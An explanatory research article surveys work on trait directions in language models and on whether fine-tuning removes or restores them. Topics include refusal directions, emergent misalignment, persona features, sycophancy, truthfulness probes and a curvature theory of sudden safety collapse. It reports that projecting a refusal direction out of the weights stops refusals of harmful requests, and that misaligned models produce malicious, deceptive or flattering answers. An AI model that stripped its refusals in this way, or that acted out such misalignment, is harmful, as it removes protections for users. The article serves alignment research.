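# Whether traits that rest on a few internal directions are easier or harder to train out of a language model

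## What does it mean for a trait to lie along one direction?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A trait is a broad disposition that shows across many unrelated prompts, such as refusing harmful requests, flattering users or answering everything in the manner of a film villain. The way a model lays out a recipe is not a trait in this sense, because it shows in only one kind of prompt. Researchers have found that they can strengthen or weaken several traits by shifting a model's internal activity along one or a few of the thousands of directions available. Developers and users also train finished models further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. It is not obvious whether fine-tuning should remove a trait concentrated in a few directions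 more or less easily than one spread widely through the model.

### Finding the direction

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running list is the residual stream, and its values for a particular text are the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open-weight model used in Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the list has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers. It marks a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, just as three numbers mark a point in a room. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions in which to change the entries.

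The usual way to find a trait direction is the difference of means. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the version for character traits, whose directions go by the name of persona vectors. Someone describes the trait in a phrase, and a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), one to bring the trait out and one to hold it down. The model under study answers questions under both. The researcher then averages its activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, averages again over all answers of each kind, and subtracts:

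v = (mean activation over answers that show the trait) − (mean activation over answers that do not)

d = v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so d has length one. The details of the method vary between papers. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) contrast two sets of prompts instead of two sets of answers, and record the activations at the last token of the user's message, before the model writes anything.

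Suppose the residual stream held three numbers instead of 5,120. Two flattering answers have activations (5, 1, 4) and (3, 3, 6), and two plain answers have (0, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 0). The flattering pair averages (4, 2, 5) and the plain pair averages (1, 2, 1), so the difference is v = (3, 0, 4). Dividing v by its length, √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, gives d = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The middle entry of d is 0 because the middle number, though it varies between answers, has the same average in both pairs.

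The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of answers, including unintended ones. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which builds a direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, warns that the result may also encode differences in content or style. Nadaf avoids this by generating an answer once and running it through the model twice, once after a prompt that presents the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that presents the same speaker as careful. The answer's words are identical both times, so the difference has to come from how the prompt presents the speaker.

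The recipe can also fail to produce a direction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried it on 53 traits in two open-weight models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce any "evil" answers, so there were none to average. A direction taken from a fine-tuned variant of the same model worked, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that the direction is missing.

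### Steering and projecting out

Once a researcher has d, there are two common things to do with it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations h while the model writes:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Lambert's version adds v without rescaling it, so α = 1 shifts the activations by the whole average gap between the two kinds of answer. For an "evil" direction, Lambert describes a model that is slightly less ethical but still largely helpful at α = 0.5, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5.

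Projecting out removes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

The product d·h, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, measures how much of the trait is present. In the three-number model, h = (2, 3, 1) gives d·h = 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 5 changes h to (5, 3, 5), which raises the product to 7. Projecting out subtracts 2d from the original h, leaving (0.8, 3, −0.6), whose product with d is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The amount subtracted in projecting out depends on the activation's own d·h, unlike the fixed shift that steering adds to every activation.

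Projection is a linear operation, so unlike the constant shift of ordinary steering, it can be folded permanently into the matrices that write to the residual stream. These are typically the token embedding, the output matrix of each attention block and the last matrix of each feedforward block. Glass and colleagues replace each such matrix W with W − ddᵀW, where ddᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part along d. After this edit, the model can no longer write along d, and nobody has to intervene while it runs.

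### Three things that can be low-dimensional

People can mean quite different things when they say that a trait is "low-dimensional" or lies in a small subspace. A subspace is the set of all points that one can reach by combining a few directions, like a flat sheet inside a room.

The claim may be about activations, meaning that the trait shows up and responds to steering along one or a few directions in the residual stream. Nadaf's persona subspace for each topic, for example, has four dimensions out of 5,120. Whether one dimension is ever enough is a separate dispute.

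The claim may instead be about how training changed the model's weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) build candidate "safety subspaces" by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, which has been trained to be helpful and harmless. Singular value decomposition then splits each matrix of differences into directions, ranked by how much of the change they account for, and the top few span the subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these subspaces are not specific to safety, because the same directions amplified both useful and harmful learning in five open-weight models.

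Or the claim may concern sensitivity, i.e. which weight changes would damage the trait. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the loss of a trait after a small weight change Δθ as

loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sharply the model's output probabilities respond to each change. That sharpness is the curvature. If one weight direction has curvature 100 and another 0.01, a step of 0.1 costs 0.5 along the steep direction and 0.00005 along the flat one. A trait is low-dimensional in this sense if a few steep directions account for nearly all the possible damage.

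The three need not coincide. An activation direction is a list of a few thousand numbers, while a weight change is a list of billions, and many different weight changes push the activations the same way. For example, adding d·uᵀ to a matrix that receives the input z shifts its output along d by u·z, so any u that overlaps with z produces a shift along d. Training can make such a change in any of several layers. The size of a weight change also doesn't measure sensitivity, because training may have moved the weights furthest along directions that have little effect and only slightly along one that has a large effect.

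When Nadaf translated the activation subspace directly into the weight matrices, the resulting directions overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as chance would predict. The fine-tuning update was concentrated, roughly a hundredfold, in a different set of weight directions. Nadaf regards the activation subspace and this second set as two aspects of the same structure, but labels this an interpretation because nobody has measured the overlap between them.

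### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token on a huge body of text. All later training is fine-tuning in the broad sense, and there are two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Lambert writes that supervised fine-tuning gives the model a specific response to learn, while learning from human feedback indicates what a better response looks like.

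Fine-tuning can change every weight, but many researchers use a cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition, in the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026):

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows, where r is the rank. The factor α sets the size of the addition and is unrelated to the steering coefficient. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, rank 8 means learning 81,920 numbers instead of about 26 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments with ranks from 1 to 512 and finds that LoRA performs much like full fine-tuning in most post-training settings. LoRA always produces a low-rank weight change, so finding one after training is not in itself evidence that the trait is low-dimensional.

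Much of the research on trait directions concerns a result that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect went away, so the code alone can't explain it. The rate also depended heavily on the questions, with 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

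Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers also found a direction, which they named the "toxic persona", that brings out misalignment in the original model and suppresses it in the misaligned ones. A definition of emergent misalignment has to exclude models that are merely broken, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts only misbehaviour that fine-tuning has increased, that appears outside the training topic, and that does not come from a loss of capability.

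### What "easy to train away" can mean

A trait that disappears from a model's answers is suppressed if the internal machinery behind it remains, and removed if that machinery is gone too. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports suppression without removal in small models trained on an artificial grammar. The researchers deleted half the grammar's rules and fine-tuned the models on text that used only the rest. The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a text, and the internal representations began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training. A test of the models' answers alone would not have shown that the representations remained.

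So "easy to train away" needs splitting up, and there are at least three things one can measure.

One way to measure how hard a trait is to remove deliberately is to count the examples or training steps needed until it no longer shows. Wang and colleagues needed about 200 good examples to correct a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Such a count measures behaviour, so by itself it doesn't show whether the trait was removed or only suppressed.

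Another test is how much of a trait survives training that isn't aimed at it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) measures this by installing a behaviour and then training on harmless data. The behaviour weakened more when the second phase continued training the same LoRA adapter than when it trained a new one. The comparison also needs a baseline. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes models whose training had made them less prone to follow cues in the prompt. After 125 steps on harmless data, the versions built on Google's Gemma had lost between 19% and 45% of that improvement. But cue following also rose in the original model, and subtracting that rise leaves a loss indistinguishable from zero.

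**How readily does the trait return?** It may creep back during ordinary training. For refusal that someone has projected out of the weights, Glass and colleagues measure how much of the edit's effect survives:

P = (R_base − R_after) / (R_base − R_edited)

R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, measured before the edit, straight after it, and again after later fine-tuning. In Llama-3-8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, the rates were 0.98, 0.04 and 0.45, so P = (0.98 − 0.45)/(0.98 − 0.04) = 0.56, meaning that 56% of the edit's effect remained after the later fine-tuning. The trait may also come back because someone trains for it again. In that case, we can compare how fast the model learns it the second time with how fast it learned it the first time. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, call a faster second round the rehearsal priming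 effect.

One of two rival expectations is that a concentrated trait is a single point of failure. If refusals of every kind depend on the same few directions, damaging those directions disables all those refusals at once, and training unrelated to refusal may do this by accident. Springer and colleagues make a similar argument when they call alignment a brittle structure.

The other expectation is that the direction works more like a switch. Turning the trait off is easy, because one shared shift works for every prompt, but the rest of the machinery stays in place, so turning the trait back on is just as easy. Glass and colleagues raise this possibility for refusal, which a model might recover through circuits it already has. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for malice. Reinforcement learning supplies only a single score per answer, so if it can produce a broadly misaligned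 model, it may be tapping a representation that was already there. Both expectations predict that deliberate removal is easy, but the first predicts that the trait is harder to restore, because the model has to rebuild the broken part.

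## Are refusal and broad character traits really one-dimensional?

Both expectations assume that a trait rests on a few directions. For refusal, the idea goes back to 2024, when Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates it. They found that removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers have since studied more kinds of refusal and many other traits. Whether a few directions are enough depends on the goal, which may be to switch a trait on, switch it off or only detect it.

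### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may refuse a request because it is harmful, is too incomplete to answer, asks for something the model can't do, such as transcribing audio, or treats the model as a person with a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted requests into 11 such categories and computed a difference-of-means direction for each in three open-weight models. They computed each direction from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

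The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while the general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Chance variation doesn't explain this gap, because directions computed from different prompts within one category typically had a similarity of 0.95 or more. But the categories also differ in topic, so some of the gap may come from the topic rather than the kind of refusal.

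Under steering, the categories looked much more alike. At high strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever of the 11 directions the researchers added. Joad and colleagues call this a shared control knob, but a model that refuses almost everything can't show much difference between directions. At a lower strength, the general safety direction and the direction for unanswerable questions both made Gemma refuse about 96% of the prompts it should refuse, but the safety direction also made it refuse 59% of harmless prompts, compared with 40% for the unanswerable-question direction. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical behaviour occurs at high strengths.

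Even with strong steering, the wording of the refusals depended on which direction was used. In one example, Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When the steering direction came from requests that treat it as human, Gemma replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand.

Projecting the directions out gave far less uniform results. On 227 prompts that Gemma normally refuses, removing the general safety direction undid only 1.8% of the refusals, although steering along the same direction had produced a refusal every time. None of the other ten directions undid more than about 14%. A direction built from 32 curated harmful prompts from the same dataset as the general safety direction undid 96% of the refusals on safety or content grounds, but only 25% of the refusals of ill-posed requests,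 those that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. Using short, plainly refused questions from all 11 categories worked best, undoing 79% of refusals on average, but it left about two thirds of the refusals of ill-posed requests in place.

To see what the categories have in common, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. At one middle layer, all 11 categories shared 893 of their top 1,000 features. The researchers conclude that refusal has a common core of features, plus others specific to particular subjects or ways of refusing.

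*Minionese* (2026) summarises two 2025 results that further complicate the one-dimensional view of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that mediate refusal, each containing countless mixtures of a few basic directions. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, and found that a model tricked into answering a harmful request may still represent it as harmful. If this also holds after fine-tuning, a model could lose its refusals but keep the recognition of harm they depend on. Mistaken refusals seem to vary along more dimensions than warranted ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes substantially more components to account for 80% of the variation in their activations.

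### Which character traits respond to one direction?

The broadest evidence on character is Zeng and colleagues' audit of 53 traits. A judge model rated each trait's strength from 0 to 100 before and after steering. A trait counts as a default if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10. It counts as steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. The rest are resistant, either because steering barely changes their scores or because the model refuses to write the examples that the steering method needs.

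| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / default / resistant | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / default / resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as a clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General character and style (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Behaviour as a primary-school teacher (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering changed exaggerated and undesirable styles most. The five most steerable traits included hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination in Qwen3-8B, and hyperbole, sycophancy and excessive validation in gpt-oss-20b. Both models showed resourcefulness, curiosity and the other agent traits by default. "Evil" is one of the five character traits resistant to steering in gpt-oss-20b. Its score rose to 62 when the model was steered with a direction taken from a fine-tuned variant, and the remaining refusals appeared partway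 through the model's written reasoning.

Default traits may still have directions that the audit missed. A trait that already scores 95 can't gain 10 points, and the audit didn't systematically subtract directions to see whether the defaults would weaken. It therefore doesn't show how concentrated patience or resourcefulness is, and those are the traits a developer would most want to keep through later training.

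Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B along two directions at once, for all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. If the traits were independent, both should appear in every pair. Both appeared in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and in the other 40 both fell sharply from the level each reached alone. In all 40, both traits were steerable rather than default. The traits may interfere with each other because they rely on the same parts of the model. But steering along two directions at full strength also pushes the activations further than steering along one, and without random directions as a control, it's hard to tell whether the traits interfere with each other or the steering damages the model more generally.

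### Inducing malice and suppressing it

Emergent misalignment allows a sharper test, because researchers can try to create the trait in a good model and remove it from a bad one. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained comparison models on sound advice from the same fields. They used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were either more or less active in the misaligned models, and picked 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to misbehaviour or safety.

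Steering along 25 of the 126 features made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering along it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In Gemma 2 9B, three different features each exceeded 30%, and each produced a different kind of malice. One made the model write fantasies about being worshipped by all humanity, and another made it write moral rules for men and women. Wang and colleagues had also found several persona features in GPT-4o, including the "toxic persona".

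A feature's power to induce misalignment didn't predict its power to suppress it. Subtracting the strongest inducers in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 did not repair misaligned models across the three fields. In Gemma 2, subtracting the worship feature, which was not the strongest inducer, brought misaligned answers close to 1% in all three. Adding back features that fine-tuning had weakened also worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening a feature linked to the model's claims to be an assistant cut misaligned answers after medical fine-tuning from 23% to 1.7%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature matches whatever drives that model's misbehaviour. The exact rates deserve some caution because each comes from 240 answers to eight questions, at whichever strength worked best.

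An informal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B compared a one-direction repair with a broader one. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model gave safe answers to 3 of 36 test questions, compared with 30 for the original model. Projecting out the average difference between the two models' activations raised the count to 10. The broader repair copied from the original model the outputs of 17 of its 784 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and raised the count to 27.

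The comparison favors the 17 heads. They were selected by searching for heads that improved medical answers, and they receive the original model's activations anew for each question, whereas the direction is fixed in advance. The experiment also used a single training run and an AI judge. It shows that one direction was a poor repair for this model, but not how many dimensions the trait has.

### How one direction can suffice when several carry the trait

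Gemma's general safety direction can make the model refuse everything, yet it is nearly useless for stopping refusals. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose three perpendicular directions contribute to refusal, and later layers produce a refusal whenever the contributions add up to more than 3. A harmful request gives (2, 2, 2), for a total of 6, and a harmless one gives (0, 0, 0).

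In this example, the first direction is sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Adding 4 along it takes the harmless request to (4, 0, 0), whose total is 4, so the model refuses. Projecting it out of the harmful request leaves (0, 2, 2), whose total is also 4, so the model still refuses.

Removing one direction, (1, 1, 1)/√3, would still stop every refusal in this example. Projecting it out subtracts the average of the three numbers from each of them, so their total is always zero. A difference of means recovers this direction if the prompts raise all three contributions equally, but gives (1, 0, 0) if they raise only the first. This may partly explain why the choice of prompts mattered so much in Gemma. If different refusals instead depended on separate sums, each with its own threshold, removing a single direction could not stop them all. The ill-posed requests that Gemma kept refusing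 look more like this case.

The same arithmetic explains why the directions act as a shared knob. A push of strength α along a direction changes the total in proportion to α times that direction's cosine similarity with (1, 1, 1)/√3, so a direction with half the cosine similarity needs twice the strength for the same effect. In Gemma, the directions for ill-posed requests did need more strength than the safety directions to make the model refuse everything.

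### Reading a trait and producing it

Researchers also use directions to detect traits, with the product d·h as the score. This kind of detector is called a linear probe, and the best direction for detection may not be the best one for steering.

Suppose an activation has two entries, (t + n, n), where t is 1 if the trait is present and 0 otherwise, and n is some unrelated quantity that varies widely, such as the formality of the text. The average difference between texts with and without the trait is (1, 0). This direction is a poor detector because n varies much more than t in the first entry. The direction (1, −1) is a perfect detector, since (t + n) − n = t. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second entry, which is unrelated to the trait, so part of the change is wasted and may have side effects. More generally, if activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same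 covariance matrix Σ, and v is the difference between the group means, the best detector points along Σ⁻¹v.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two ends in three models. To compare steering effects, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best detectors scored text with the property above text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. But the best detector had only 21–64% of the difference of means' steering effect for truthfulness, while it steered about as well for sentiment, so the gap in steering depends on the concept.

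Ordinary probes use directions that have little influence on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large influence, which improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Using the difference of means doesn't guarantee control either. *Rift* (2026) describes a deception direction of this kind that separated lies from honest answers well, but subtracting it from a lying Qwen2.5-1.5B model restored the truth in none of eight attempts. The model is small and eight attempts are very few, but the result is a reason not to assume that a direction that detects a behaviour also controls it. Similarly, if a model's reading along a trait direction falls during fine-tuning, the behaviour may not have changed.

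### What "low-dimensional" can fairly claim

All of this concerns activations and not weights. Even for activations, the fair claim differs from trait to trait.

One direction can switch refusal on, and one well-chosen direction can switch off most refusals of harmful requests, though refusals of ill-posed requests depend partly on other factors. Any of several directions can induce malice, but the best one to subtract varies with the model and the data that misaligned it. These results support "a few directions" rather than "one". Nadaf's persona subspace, which has four dimensions, also fits that description.

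Sycophancy looks more like a family of traits. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studied simple claims such as "18 − 12 = 5" in Qwen3-30B. The direction for praising the user was nearly perpendicular to the direction for agreeing with a false claim. The directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones had a similarity of 0.99 in early layers, but only 0.07 by layer 25. The researchers could steer each behaviour with little effect on the others. Comparing examples less carefully can produce a direction that mixes these behaviours. The sycophancy direction in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) captured agreement in general, and steering against it also cut agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 30% when the prompt was neutral. So "low-dimensional" reasonably describes flattery or false agreement, but not sycophancy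 as a whole.

Honesty is the clearest case of a trait that is easier to detect than to control. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, from logical to ethical. Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on the others, but were close to chance on answers that the model had changed to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including these answers, worked on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. The researchers extracted several such directions, all perpendicular to one another. Yet steering along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

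*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses an experiment on character as a whole, in which models played 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost. A few components captured much of the variation between the roles, but a single one was not enough. The paper calls this evidence promising but limited because it comes from one study of smaller open models.

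## What does theory predict for a trait that rests on few directions?

Steering and projecting out act on activations, whereas fine-tuning changes weights, so the theory starts with how sensitive a trait is to weight changes. Suppose that small changes to the weights barely affect the trait except along a few directions. Whether fine-tuning damages the trait then depends on how far it moves the weights along those directions. There is a simple argument that fine-tuning should hardly move the weights along them.

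### Why a random update should be harmless

A fine-tuning update unrelated to a trait can be modeled as a step in a random direction. In a model with n weights, the step's squared length is, by symmetry, divided evenly on average among n perpendicular directions. If the trait has d sensitive directions, their share is d/n on average. With 10 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one part in a hundred million.

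Springer and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which they then argue is false reassurance. For a random step of length η,

expected loss ≈ η² Tr(F) / 2n

where Tr(F), the trace of the Fisher matrix, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The formula contains the total curvature but not how it is distributed. A trait with 10 directions of curvature 100 and a trait with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 both have a total of 1,000, so a random step of length 1 among a billion weights costs each of them 0.0000005 on average. Concentration matters only when the step isn't random. If the same step points along the steepest direction, it costs the concentrated trait 50 and the spread-out one 0.5.

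Random weight changes are mostly harmless. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and measured its safety on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They conclude with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the safety score exactly unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. But a short move along the worst direction they found destroyed every ability they tested, including safety.

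Actual fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Moving the weights towards Qwen's own later version of the model did about as little harm as random noise. Moving them along the direction learned from one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, degraded the model sooner. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction learned from ten steps of training on harmful requests, while maths, coding and general knowledge survived.

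So real updates aren't random, and Nadaf measured how far from random they are, for misalignment rather than refusal. Nadaf used the log-probability that Qwen2.5-14B gives to misaligned answers minus the log-probability it gives to aligned ones, on questions unrelated to the training data. A random weight direction had a cosine similarity of 0.0000029 with the direction that raises this margin fastest. For the first training step on real text, the similarity was around 0.02, several thousand times higher. But it was 0.023 for harmless chat and only 0.019 for insecure code, so most of this overlap has nothing to do with bad content. Insecure code did push harder towards misalignment than the same code framed as teaching material, by about 7% of the push they shared.

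Ponkshe and colleagues took the weight directions that alignment training had changed most and measured what share of a later update's squared length fell within them. The share was about the same as for random subspaces of equal size, whether the update came from maths problems or from harmful answers, which seems to support the random picture. But that part of the update affected behaviour more than an equally large random part did, so overlap in length alone doesn't measure damage.

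### From curvature to a fourth-power law

Fragility is harder to explain when training initially avoids the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues argue that training can still reach them later, because its path through the weights is curved.

They define a model's utility for a trait as the average log-probability it gives to the ideal responses, such as refusals of harmful requests, and the trait loss as the drop in this average. They assume the starting model matches the ideal responses exactly, so no change to the weights can improve the trait. The slope of the loss is therefore zero at the starting weights, and the loss from a small weight change Δθ is approximately the curvature term, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ.

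Their argument needs three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights is g, and P is the projection onto the d steepest directions of F.

Low-rank sensitivity means that each of those d directions has a curvature of at least some positive λ, while the curvatures of all the others add up to almost nothing. Initial orthogonality means that the gradient barely points into the steep directions, so that ‖Pg‖ is close to zero. Curvature coupling is the condition

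‖F^½ P (∇g) g‖ ≥ γ

for some positive γ. Here ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and (∇g)g describes how the gradient itself changes as the weights move along it. The condition requires the gradient to turn into the steep directions once training is under way. The factor F^½ gives more weight to steeper directions.

Springer and colleagues then treat training as a continuous slide downhill, dθ/dt = −g(θ), where t is training time. For small t,

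θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + (t²/2)(∇g) g

Because of initial orthogonality, the first term contributes almost nothing along the steep directions. The second term does contribute, and the drift it causes grows as t². Weighted by steepness, the drift is at least γt²/2. The loss is half the square of this weighted drift:

loss ≥ ½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

If damage grows with the fourth power of training time, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 2⁴ = 16. Springer and colleagues suggest that this is why safety can seem to fail suddenly when the underlying change is smooth.

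A made-up model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can damage a trait even when the first gradient shows no threat to it. The weight x serves a new task and y carries the trait. The fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy, the trait loss is 50y² (a curvature of 100), and both weights start at zero. The starting gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first moves only x. As x grows, increasing y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training starts to move y too. Early on, x ≈ t and y ≈ 0.1t², where t is training time, so the trait loss is about 0.5t⁴, which is 0.03 at t = 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 1.

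If the starting gradient does point into the steep directions, drift grows as t and loss as t², so doubling the training time only quadruples the loss. The same square law appears when a model is taught one task after another. According to *PaLoRA* (2026), halving the size of a step cuts the expected forgetting of the old task to a quarter, but cuts progress on the new task only by half. This benefit applies to each step separately, because two half-steps in the same direction end where one full step would have, with the same total forgetting.

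### How well does the fourth-power law hold up?

The assumption of a perfect starting model is the easiest to doubt. Developers train a model for many goals at once, so some small weight change would probably make it refuse a little better. If so, the slope isn't zero, and fine-tuning can damage or improve the trait in direct proportion to t. Springer and colleagues show that their results also hold if the loss is only assumed to be at least the curvature term minus a cubic error. But this bound must hold for small changes in every direction, which still rules out a slope, because a small step up the slope would improve the trait by more than the cubic error allows. The weaker assumption therefore covers a model that refuses imperfectly only if no small weight change would improve its refusals.

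The law also applies only to early training, and it can fail even at the very beginning. If the starting gradient in the two-weight model had a small component of 0.01 that pushed y upwards, then y ≈ 0.01t + 0.1t², and the first-order term would be the larger one until t = 0.1. If the trait instead had a slight curvature of 0.01 along x, the movement of x would change the trait by 0.005t², which also exceeds 0.5t⁴ until t = 0.1. The general proof has a similar gap. Its error term is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so without a further assumption about that term, the proof doesn't guarantee fourth-power growth at the start of training. The steep directions may also rotate as the weights change, and the coupling then has to be strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

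Practical training also differs from the continuous descent in the theory. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales the update for each weight, and its first step moves every weight by the same amount, even if some have much smaller gradients. A gradient that nearly avoids the steep directions can therefore produce a step that moves substantially along them. Many training runs also raise the learning rate gradually from near zero. During a linear rise, training time as the theory defines it grows as the square of the number of steps, so plain t² damage would look like a fourth power when plotted against steps. A fourth-power curve in such a plot would therefore not be enough to confirm curvature coupling.

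Springer and colleagues don't report one. Their experiments check whether the trait's curvature is low-rank and whether finished updates overlap with its steep directions.

For the first check, they estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, and a few directions dominated in every type of weight matrix. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. Before alignment, the steepest direction held 49% of the measured curvature for refusal and 27% for a science quiz. The quiz was also fairly low-rank, with an estimated rank of 11 against 8 for refusal, so safety differs from other skills in degree. The paper also reports that alignment training makes safety curvature roughly a hundred times smaller, which fits poorly with the idea that alignment makes a trait sharp.

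For the second check, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed ΔθᵀFΔθ for each finished update. An AI judge scored the harmfulness of each model's answers from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
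| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When all the weights could change, the bad-advice datasets overlapped with the steep directions about as much as openly harmful data did, and the ordinary datasets overlapped much less. This supports the curvature formula, since updates that moved further along steep directions mostly did more harm. But the selected instructions did serious damage in both models, although their overlap was similar to that of ordinary data. Maths problems, one of the ordinary datasets, also made Qwen almost as harmful as financial advice did.

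The final overlap does not show whether an update pointed into the steep directions from the first step or curved into them later. Springer and colleagues did not compute the coupling, because the second derivatives require too much computation, and they measured harm only at the end of training. They have therefore not tested the fourth power, which remains a theoretical result.

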